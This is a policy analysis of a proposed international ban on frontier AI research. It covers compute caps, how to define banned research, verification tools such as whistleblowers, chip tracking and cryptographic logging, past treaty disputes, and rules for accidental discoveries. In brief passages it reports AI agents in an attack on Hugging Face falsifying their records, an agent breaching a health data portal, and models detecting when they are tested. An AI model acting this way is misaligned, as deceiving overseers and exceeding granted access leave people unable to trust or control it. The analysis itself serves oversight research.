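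IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, to write guidelines on these thresholds. It does not think automation yet justifies applying the guidelines, and it says companies need not follow them exactly. They would therefore be an emergency plan rather than a limit that a laboratory could breach. IFP also hopes the United States and China will develop common guidelines through their new AI dialogue. But the same report recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead from about eight months to possibly two years or more. China would therefore have good reason to question whether the talks were meant to improve safety or to preserve that lead.

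### Would a compute cap fail without research limits?

The MIRI agreement says that restricting research is normally a bad idea but is necessary in this case, because inspectors enforcing a cap on computation would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters as methods improve.

The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. According to MIRI's *Summary*, one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the largest unmonitored cluster equals about 48 to 160 home computers. If methods improve threefold a year, a single home computer could match what that cluster can train today after roughly 3.5 to 4.6 years. At ten times a year, which IFP thinks may be the minimum rate, it would take about two years. A home computer's smaller memory would delay this somewhat. Once home computers reached that level, governments would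 have to either monitor private homes, which the drafters think would be wrong and perhaps impossible, or give up the cap.

A critic can reply that the largest improvements may depend on large experiments, so a low enough cap would slow research by itself, and that automation may not speed up progress much. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests suggest a faster trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If these replies are right, a cap would last longer, but they do not show that a fixed cap could last for the decades that the drafters think a halt might need.

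### Can drafters define dangerous research in advance?

A ban is fair only if people can tell what it forbids. Parts of Article VIII meet that standard fairly well. Engineers know whether they are designing a data-centre chip, and most people who work on training across scattered computers know that they are doing so. Even so, exactly what these parts forbid depends on the wording. Some hospitals use a form of decentralised training to build a shared model without pooling their patients' records. The web version would restrict improvements to that method, whereas MIRI's report would restrict them only if they helped someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

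The first category is the hardest to define, because its key words, "significantly" and "dramatically", describe results that researchers don't have yet. One drafter has conceded in an online discussion that the team lacks good answers about the details of Article VIII. A reader there suggested more precise tests. Researchers might have to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, or show that their system fails without knowledge of the task's field. Another test would ban a system that works well when other people copy it into a different field.

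The copying test is attractive because an inspector could run it, but it also comes after the discovery, and much useful statistical work would fail it. The drafters would let a technical body clarify the rules as science changes. That is sensible for methods nobody has imagined, but in proposing it they concede the critic's point that the treaty cannot define all dangerous research in advance. Criminal penalties should therefore apply only after the body has published a clear ruling.

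### Can a ban spare safety research?

Supporters of a research limit want time to make AI safe, so the ban would defeat its purpose if it also stopped safety research. But safety and capability research overlap. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, showed how to train AI from people's judgments of its behaviour. The same technique later helped to turn language models into popular chatbots. Under Article VIII, an official looking at the early experiments would have had to guess whether their benefit to safety or their contribution to capabilities mattered more.

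Automation makes this choice harder, because a rule that stopped all automated research might prevent some of the safety work that a pause is meant to allow. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given similar time. The result comes from the company that makes the models, and one project doesn't prove that AI can solve the main safety problems.

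The MIRI drafters doubt that automation will make AI safe soon. An early system would have to be either trustworthy enough to help or useful under tight control, and they think neither is likely. They would rather people worked on the problem for many years. Their draft lets the technical body make exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, but Article VIII needs a similar exception. For example, the body could approve a safety project in advance, keep any unexpected improvement confidential, and let the team continue the rest of the study. IFP's version of pacing suits safety research better because it would move resources towards it.

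### Do the benefits outweigh the costs?

The drafters argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. People could keep using today's AI and developing applications. The drafters would lift the restrictions once safety researchers had a years-long record of success and governments could prevent misuse.

Critics can dispute the 10 per cent, or accept it and still object. The ban's benefit depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which might be very little if only careful countries obeyed it. Its drawbacks would start at once and could last for decades. IFP warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. The two chip categories would also restrict an industry whose main companies employ roughly a million people, by the drafters' estimate, although most of them do not design or invent anything.

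A research ban also gives governments power that they could misuse. An agency that interviews scientists about their work could harass dissidents, and officials could classify a rival company's method as banned while approving a favoured firm's. IFP therefore wants to avoid any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. The drafters concede this risk, but they think superintelligence would leave as few as one to ten people in control of unprecedented power. That comparison is a strong argument for limiting research if superintelligence is close and the ban would stop it, but it doesn't help their case otherwise. Anyone who doubts either condition has better reason to choose IFP's plan, which sacrifices little if the danger from superintelligence never arrives.

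### Freedom of research and speech

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, commits states to respect the "freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". It also recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Under Article 4, governments may limit these rights only by law, in a way compatible with the nature of the rights, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

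China ratified the covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so only China has a full duty to respect Article 15. A narrow ban on research that could kill large numbers of people might meet the conditions in Article 4. The UN committee that monitors the covenant accepts precautions against unacceptable harm, but it expects states to strictly justify any limit on the content of research. A category of banned research that an official can widen overnight would be much harder to justify than one fixed in a statute.

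In the United States, the First Amendment would be the main obstacle. Courts would probably give Congress more room to forbid an experiment than a lecture or article about it. The MIRI drafters rely on an American precedent for restricting information, the "born secret" doctrine. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. A 1954 act let private companies see some of this information so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop.

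The best-known test of the doctrine was *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979. The magazine planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article because he thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment.

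The case is weak support for a ban on publishing AI methods. The government had won only a temporary order about a specific weapon, and even that failed to keep the information secret. A training method can help with translation or medicine as well as cyberattack, so a court would find it harder to call the method itself dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that the United States has also placed secrecy orders on hundreds of patents related to cryptography. Those orders show that officials can restrict dual-use inventions one at a time.

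An American court could also put the United States in breach. If the government promised other states that it would stop private publication and a court then upheld an author's right to publish, the promise would still bind the country under international law. American negotiators would have to exclude protected speech from the agreement or accept that risk.

### Opposition in Washington and Beijing

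The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China, and neither government wants to slow AI development. Trump has rejected any attempt to "control or stifle" superintelligence, and his Treasury secretary argues that American laboratories must keep their lead. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports keeping AI under human control but opposes efforts to obstruct other countries' AI development. In 2025, China's State Council adopted an "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology rapidly through the economy. A research ban would conflict with both governments' policies, even if each would like the other to accept one.

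MIRI thinks many developments could prompt governments to act quickly, such as a crisis, a surge of public support for regulation, or a better understanding of AI's dangers among policymakers. It still suggests reaching its agreement in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about their most powerful systems, and warn each other before major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits later. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has agreed to warn the other before a large training run.

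## Could a breach by research be detected?

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, often for months. Testing an idea for a better training method may take only a single server. Governments could watch data centres for forbidden training runs, but they would mostly need evidence from people, documents and code to detect forbidden research.

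A published model can sometimes provide evidence too. On 12 November 2026 the American researcher Will Depue reported that a model's weights can reveal which chips its developer used. Before training starts, a computer fills the weights with pseudorandom numbers, whose arrangement depends partly on the type of chip, and traces of the pattern can survive training. According to Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*, Depue found the pattern of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts for export to China, in six models from four Chinese companies. His method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had already named it. The pattern could help enforce an American export control, but it doesn't show where the chips were, who owned them or what the laboratory was studying, so it would provide little evidence of forbidden research.

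### How much computation does a discovery take?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. For each one, he added up the computation for every model trained in the original research paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

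Barnett found that a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of these innovations, and so would a limit on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives that amount as about 10²¹ FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so eight of them running at 40 per cent of full speed would reach 10²¹ FLOP in about 3.6 days. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the same eight chips could repeat them in about three and a half hours.

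The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 chips unmonitored, so its rules on chips would not have revealed the roughly half of Barnett's innovations that could have been developed on eight. Lowering the limit to eight would not help much, because Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, though he notes that it is more than an average consumer owns.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, so the true amount of computation behind each innovation was probably higher. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to save computation, and under a strict limit they would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they did the same arithmetic more efficiently. Some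 of these still needed many chips at once. The work on ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

The trend is more encouraging for inspectors. The computation used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware used by about 2.1. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation would involve about 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to find. But laboratories may have used more chips only because they had more. A better reason for hope is that Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods show their benefits only at large scale, so a secret team would need a more visible cluster to test them.

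### Finding a hidden project

Scher asks how governments could verify a ban on frontier AI research, without deciding exactly what the ban should cover. He considers three kinds of violator:

- a government with a secret project and hidden data centres
- a known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that has the skill to advance the frontier but generally obeys the law
- a rogue academic or small group with few resources, which would probably make slow progress unless it found an entirely new approach

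Inspectors can visit the company, but they first have to discover that the other projects exist.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, and five for checking what declared chips are doing. The other three would stop methods, data and research-capable models from spreading, which prevents violations instead of revealing them.

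He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective methods against covert projects. A whistleblower programme would give researchers a secure, anonymous way to report secret work and a reason to use it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone reporting their own government may value asylum for their family more than money.

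The chance that someone reports a project rises quickly with the number of people involved. If each of 100 participants independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. The true figure could be much lower, because colleagues influence one another and a government can choose loyal staff. Still, defectors exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme.

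Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants, and follow payments for rented chips or new staff. They can also read what scientists publish and notice when scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals and concluded that the work had become secret. AI research offers fewer clues than a nuclear programme, which needs uranium and large industrial plants. But Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so agencies would at least know whom to watch.

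A criminal ban would also discourage many people from trying. Scher guesses that it would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Those who continued would presumably be the most willing to hide their work.

Searches could settle some suspicions, because researchers usually write down their ideas and results. Whether anyone may search depends on the kind of limit. A national agency enforcing national law can ask a court for a warrant, but foreign inspectors can search only if a treaty allows it. Scher suggests warrants from an international judge approved by the host country. Political commitments and company pledges normally give outsiders no right to search, so outsiders depend on staff who speak up or an auditor the company has agreed to admit.

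### Watching known laboratories

A company that admits inspectors is easier to check. Scher prefers to have an AI system review all of the company's code, experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only suspected violations, such as code for a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not see the company's other secrets. Companies already use AI in much the same way to look for bugs in code. The harder part is proving to a foreign government that the system has reviewed everything and that nobody has tricked it.

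Inspectors could also check the code for training runs on large, monitored clusters for methods they do not recognise. If a team developed a better method on a small hidden cluster, it would want far more chips to build a powerful model with it, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Inspectors would then detect the method when the team used it, but not the earlier research. They would detect neither if the team had a large secret data centre of its own.

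An unfamiliar method would not by itself prove a breach. Companies keep many methods secret, so a laboratory could say that it made the discovery before the ban took effect. To deal with this, laboratories could deposit a sealed description of their existing methods on the day the agreement took effect. A laboratory would then have to explain any method missing from its deposit.

Inspectors could also test finished models. If an agreement holds both computation and methods steady, models should stop improving, so a sudden gain would suggest that someone had broken one of the rules. But scientists cannot yet reliably predict how good a model should be from what went into it, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Inspectors also can't test models they don't know about.

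He is uncertain how easy it would be to verify a research ban, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could misuse verification mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The mechanisms he lists include monitoring software on scientists' work devices, interviews with people close to them, and secure workplaces where they cannot bring their phones. A whistleblower programme is much less intrusive. Automated review falls in between, because human inspectors would not see most of the material but software would still scan everything a scientist writes at work.

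### Proving what a data centre did

Researchers have studied verification of large-scale AI training and deployment in more depth than verification of AI research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper partly from the research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of evidence. They are security features inside AI chips, taps on network cables, sensors outside the chips that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

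Inspectors would check that a model's weights came from the declared data and code when verifying training, and that its answers came from the declared model when verifying deployment. In both cases, they would also need to know that no chips were doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would amount to about 120,000 chip-days, roughly 4,000 times the 29 chip-days in the worked example above. They chose this scope partly to leave small activities alone, and most of the experiments in Barnett's study would fall outside it.

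In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that methods improve fast and that developers can train models across many small data centres.

Their scheme relies on cryptographic commitments. A computer turns a file into a short string, called a hash, that does not reveal the contents but would change if anyone altered them. The data centre's operator gives inspectors hashes of the centre's work as it is done. Later the inspectors ask for the files behind some of these hashes. The operator sends those files to a neutral data centre that both countries built and trust, where a program checks them without showing them to either side.

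*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passes through. Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If an operator has misreported a fraction p of its records, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record 96 per cent of the time.

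This method works better for model weights than for research. The largest models' weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, but what an experiment teaches may fit in a sentence that a scientist can remember. Re-running a computation also shows only what the code did, so someone still has to decide whether the purpose was to improve a medical scanner or to find a banned training method.

The table shows which methods are ready and how much they would help with an experiment on eight hidden chips.

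| Method | Readiness | Value against a small hidden experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now, but of uncertain effectiveness | The best chance of finding it |
| Physical inspection of declared data centres | Could start as soon as states allow access | None |
| AI review of code at declared laboratories | Similar tools exist; proof of full coverage does not | Only if the team also works on monitored devices |
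| Security features in existing chips | Available on some leading chips; may not withstand a determined state | Little |
| Network taps and power sensors | Designs and early pilots | None, unless inspectors know about the chips |
| New security features in chips | Several years away | Only if the hidden chips have them |

The two reports disagree about the human sources. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowing, interviews or intelligence could each verify compliance alone if fully developed, although they call the effectiveness of each one unclear. Harack and colleagues do not think an agreement should rest mainly on people, because people's evidence may be unreliable. Governments could avoid relying on people to enforce rules about large training runs by investing in hardware. A ban on small experiments would have to rely mostly on human sources, which Harack and colleagues trust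 least.

They are also more hopeful about devices outside the chips, which they think engineers might build and install after several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most technical methods needed years of development, but that inspectors could achieve much of the same by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model as needing further research.

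Chip tracking can miss small-scale research done on consumer graphics chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of tracking techniques, does not cover these chips, although Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful of them are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A government that tracked every graphics chip would have to monitor millions of gamers to find a few researchers.

### Trials of verification hardware

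Engineers are starting to test some of these ideas on working machines. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project inside a government-funded research institute. The company plans to equip two servers, each containing eight H100s, with devices that check where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute will choose how to attack the system without showing Lucid its plans first, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

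One of the project's targets is to estimate the chips' work from their power use to within 10 per cent. That would help to check a declared training run. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10 per cent error equals the work of 10,000, so power readings alone could not reveal an experiment on eight chips. Lucid says that its system is not ready for a treaty, that nobody has worked out how to scale it up, and that it cannot verify anything about undeclared chips.

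Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, is building a pilot to verify inference, the running of finished models. Its head, Tom Milton, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on such technology and that total spending so far is below £15 million. He is asking the British government to invest in the field, so he has an interest in showing that the field lacks money. Even so, the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues describe have hardly begun.

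Neither company has reported test results yet, and both projects concern declared machines. If the projects succeed, they will make it easier to verify limits on large-scale training and deployment, but will help much less with verifying a ban on research.

### When AI does the research

A secret project now needs skilled people as well as chips, and any of those people might reveal it. If AI systems can do most of the work, as Anthropic and OpenAI expect, the project would need only chips, a capable model and a handful of staff. In the earlier example, cutting participants from 100 to five lowers the yearly chance of a report from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. Scher adds that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

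Inspectors would have to watch chips that run models as well as those that train them. Programs could look for signs of forbidden research in the questions people send to a model, its answers and its use of tools. AI companies already scan for other banned uses. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so governments could be confident of detecting a breach only if nearly every suitable cluster were watched.

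A stricter approach would allow chips to run only approved models. The approving body would have to be sure that each model could not do AI research, and no test can yet show that. Scher also suggests stopping developers from making models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data. That rule would come too late for models that already write most of their developers' code, and it would make new models worse at coding, which millions of people use them for.

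An October 2026 proposal calls for factories to spend about ten years making "inference-only" chips instead of chips suitable for training new models, two of its authors told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Researchers would gradually find it harder to test new training methods as their old chips wore out. But an AI system running on the permitted chips could still work through ideas and write the code for later experiments.

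Automation also helps inspectors in two ways. Constantly monitoring software raises weaker legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring scientists, and AI agents can leave a fuller record than people do. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done because OpenAI had kept their messages and reasoning. But the agents had falsified some of their records, and OpenAI had chosen to let the investigators in, whereas a government running a secret project could refuse them access.

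### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for such a refusal. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory at short notice, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but governments may also avoid demanding one because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a demand in return.

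Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would need changes to work for AI research. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before they enter the country. A chemical plant may still hold traces of a nerve agent after 12 hours, but an AI laboratory can delete files in minutes. The convention also lets the host protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment and logging off computers, which hold most of the evidence in an AI laboratory. An agreement on AI research would therefore have to require laboratories to keep records that they cannot alter without being detected, such as files whose hashes inspectors already hold.

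The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Its members spent years negotiating one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies and governments could make both objections to inspections of AI research, perhaps with more force, since a copied file can give away years of work. Trial inspections might show how serious the risk to secrets is. Milton notes that Britain held mock inspections at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to see whether they could prove compliance without revealing secrets, and he suggests doing the same at data centres.

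Even with good technology, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors might also be spies. The treaty signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests lawful because neither side would accept the other's terms for checking them. Negotiators on AI could likewise limit large training runs, which they can hope to verify, and leave small experiments alone.

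## Who decides whether research has crossed the line?

If inspectors find records of an experiment that looks forbidden, the laboratory may reply that the method is old or that it saves too little computation to count. Someone then has to establish what the scientists did and decide whether the agreement forbids it. No court does this automatically. The International Court of Justice can rule only on states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so much depends on the agreement's own procedure.

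### Self-judgment, consultation and rulings

If an agreement has no procedure for deciding whether research has crossed the line, each state judges for itself. This is quick and needs nobody's consent, but the accused state can reach the opposite conclusion, as both superpowers did over the ABM Treaty. The International Law Commission also warns that a state that retaliates for a breach that never happened may itself have broken the law.

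In a consultation, the two sides must exchange questions and evidence. This can clear up a misunderstanding, but it leads to a finding of breach only if the accused state agrees to one.

A standing body can overrule the accused state only if the treaty gives it that power, and many treaties do not. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, the members' council and conference can help settle a dispute but cannot impose a solution, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*.

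### Cuba's complaint

The Biological Weapons Convention relies on its members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems with the treaty, as they promise to do in Article V. They later agreed that any member could call a formal meeting of all members, and two have done so.

On 21 October 1996, an American plane built to spray drug crops flew over Cuba on its way to Grand Cayman. About two months later, Cuba asked the United States to explain a cloud of smoke the plane had released. Cuban officials had just found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, and came to believe the plane had dropped it. The United States replied that the plane carried no spraying equipment and that its pesticide tanks held extra fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). An American entomologist told the newspaper that the insect was already widespread in the region.

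The members met in Geneva in August 1997. Cuba and the United States had 30 minutes each to present their cases, according to UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022). The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some members thought holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult, while others thought it had left questions open.

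The members then sent written comments. Several found no link between the flight and the insects, and others remained unconvinced or wanted more time. In December the British chairman, Ian Soutar, reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". He blamed the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, notes that the United States could have sought independent DNA tests to trace the insects' origin. Cuba wanted an investigation, which the United States opposed, but Cuba did not ask the UN Secretary-General for one. Still, Zanders thinks more technical advice would not have changed the result, because every participant, including Cuba and the United States, had to agree to any conclusion. The case also raised the question of whether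 the convention covers attacks with insects at all, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022).

### Russia's complaint

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for projects in the former Soviet republics to secure dangerous germs and keep weapons scientists in peaceful work. Ukraine joined under a 2005 agreement. When Russia invaded in February 2022, it claimed that the Ukrainian laboratories were doing military research for the Pentagon.

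Russia compiled a dossier of more than 300 pages, including documents that it said it had captured. Zanders, who considers the allegations false, found that many of the documents had been on public websites for years. Russia also accused the laboratories of destroying germ samples to hide evidence. The laboratories had followed advice from the World Health Organization, which feared that fighting might release the germs.

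In June 2022 Russia sent the United States a list of questions and gave it ten days to answer. The Americans said the attached documents were unreadable and asked for legible copies, but Russia refused and called a formal meeting. In September, 89 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) heard Russia's case and the replies from Ukraine and the United States. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) says they reached no consensus on the outcome. Russia had kept adding new accusations, so Ukraine and the United States could never answer them all.

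Russia then became the first country to use Article VI, which lets a member take a complaint to the UN Security Council. It proposed a commission of the Council's 15 members, to report by the end of November. Russia and the United States would both have judged the case, and Ukraine would have had no seat. Several Council members wanted a precise mandate first. Albania's representative said Russia's documents contained no tangible evidence of a violation, according to a United Nations summary. The UN's disarmament office told the Council it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, although it had no mandate to investigate.

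On 2 November Russia and China voted for the commission, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal therefore got two of the nine votes it needed. Diplomats later disagreed about whether the three votes against amounted to a veto. Zanders thinks they did not, because the proposal was procedural, but lawyers for at least one permanent member thought it was substantive. If the lawyers are right, a permanent member can block any investigation of itself. The United States and China are permanent members, so an AI treaty that copied Article VI could protect the two leading AI powers from investigation.

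Whether an investigation happens also depends on the voting rule. In *The BWC*, Klotz and Sims distinguish a "green-light" procedure, in which a council must approve an investigation, from a "red-light" one, in which the investigation goes ahead unless the council stops it. If the Security Council had needed nine votes to stop Russia's proposed commission, the three votes against it would not have been enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a red-light rule for its challenge inspections, which only a three-quarters majority of its council can stop. Such a rule makes it harder for powerful states to shield themselves from investigation, but it also lets baseless complaints lead to official inquiries.

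Neither case ended with a finding of breach or an agreed statement that the accused had complied. A dispute about AI research would be just as hard to resolve, and there would be less time to do it. Cuba's case took 168 days from the formal request to the chairman's letter. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a laboratory could build the disputed model with about 40 per cent less computation after that long.

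### The MIRI draft's council

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can go to the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China.

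Scientific questions would usually go first to the technical body's Research Controls division. A laboratory might avoid a dispute by asking the division for a ruling before starting an experiment. But only the Executive Council can determine that a state has violated the agreement. The Council can then demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which Scher and colleagues define broadly enough to include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

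A council of two can act in days, but only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The draft doesn't require a member to step aside when the council is judging that member's conduct. A finding against the United States or China would therefore need that country's own vote. Challenge inspections also need consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories. India or France could face an inspection and then sanctions without having a vote on either.

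The drafters chose this design because they doubt that any agreement could work without the two leading AI powers, which are unlikely to let other countries judge them. The technical body must also give both governments everything it learns, so each could form its own opinion of the other. In a dispute between them, each would still be judging for itself, though with far better information than the superpowers had in the 1980s.

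This is particularly dangerous because Article XII lets a state take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without the council's prior approval. The council reviews the action afterwards, but a state on the council could block any finding that its own attack was unjustified.

A better design would leave the response to the council but have a panel of independent scientists establish the facts. The panel, with no members from the accused country, could decide by majority what an experiment did and whether it fell within a banned category. The laboratory would have to suspend the disputed work until the panel decided, which might take several weeks. The United States or China could still veto any penalty, but only after the panel had published its findings.

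### When nobody meant to make the discovery

An accidental discovery is the hardest case to judge, because the scientists may have obeyed every rule until they saw the result. An agreement could punish them whatever they intended, or only if they knew the work was forbidden or did it deliberately. It could also leave the accident unpunished but require the laboratory to report the discovery, stop follow-up experiments, restrict access to the notes and hold back publication.

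Suppose a laboratory accidentally discovers a banned training method. Reporting it would mean losing a commercial advantage worth $500,000. If the laboratory stays silent, it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and the fine for any offence is $10 million. Staying silent would therefore cost it an average of $1 million in fines.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
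|---|---|---|---|
| Punish the result | $10.5 million | $1 million | Silence |
| Punish only knowledge or intent | $500,000, plus the risk that officials doubt the accident | Nothing, if the laboratory drops the method | Silence |
| Require reporting and containment | $500,000 | $1 million | Reporting |

Punishing the result means officials don't have to prove what anyone was thinking, and it gives laboratories a reason to avoid risky experiments. But a scientist who reports an accident is certain to be fined, and could probably escape the fine by hiding it.

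A rule based on knowledge or intent is fairer but gives nobody a reason to come forward. It also rewards scientists for not looking closely at their own results. Automation makes this worse, because AI agents can run thousands of experiments before any person reads the results. A laboratory could truthfully say that nobody there knew its research had crossed the line. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat a laboratory as knowing whatever a reasonable check of its records would have shown.

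Of the three rules, only the duty to report and contain gives the laboratory in this example a reason to disclose, because the penalty is for hiding the discovery. But if the method were worth $5 million, silence would again be cheaper unless the fine rose above $50 million or the chance of getting caught rose above 50 per cent. A government could also pay for what it takes, as the United States does when it compensates inventors for damage caused by a secrecy order. Many scientists would report without doing this calculation, since most of them want to obey the law, as Scher and colleagues observe.

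The best combination is a duty to report and contain the discovery, no penalty for making it by accident, and heavy penalties for concealing it or continuing the work. The MIRI draft includes the reporting system but does not expressly protect the people who use it.

The draft is stricter about training. A government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits was meant to create superintelligence. That is reasonable for a large run, because the developer can calculate its size in advance. The draft does not extend the presumption to research, where it would be unfair to apply it to a discovery that nobody could have predicted.

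Governments, like laboratories, must choose whether to report an accident. Under international law, a state can usually breach an obligation without intending to, so if a treaty banned a research result, a government that reported its laboratory's accidental discovery of it might be admitting a breach. The treaty should therefore state that prompt reporting and containment fulfil the obligation. Governments would also worry about who sees the report. Scher and colleagues mention an intelligence agency rule that the recipient of a secret may not pass it on without the source's permission. That would limit further leaks, but the recipient would still have the secret.

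### What would trigger the incident channel?

The new US–China incident channel could carry warnings about some research accidents, but the two governments have not published a list of which incidents qualify. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

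Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates deliberate attacks from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. She thinks an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

The July attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. That breach would meet neither test if it affected nothing in the United States or China and caused no serious harm. Accidentally discovering a better training method would not qualify under any of these accounts unless it also led to a dangerous incident.

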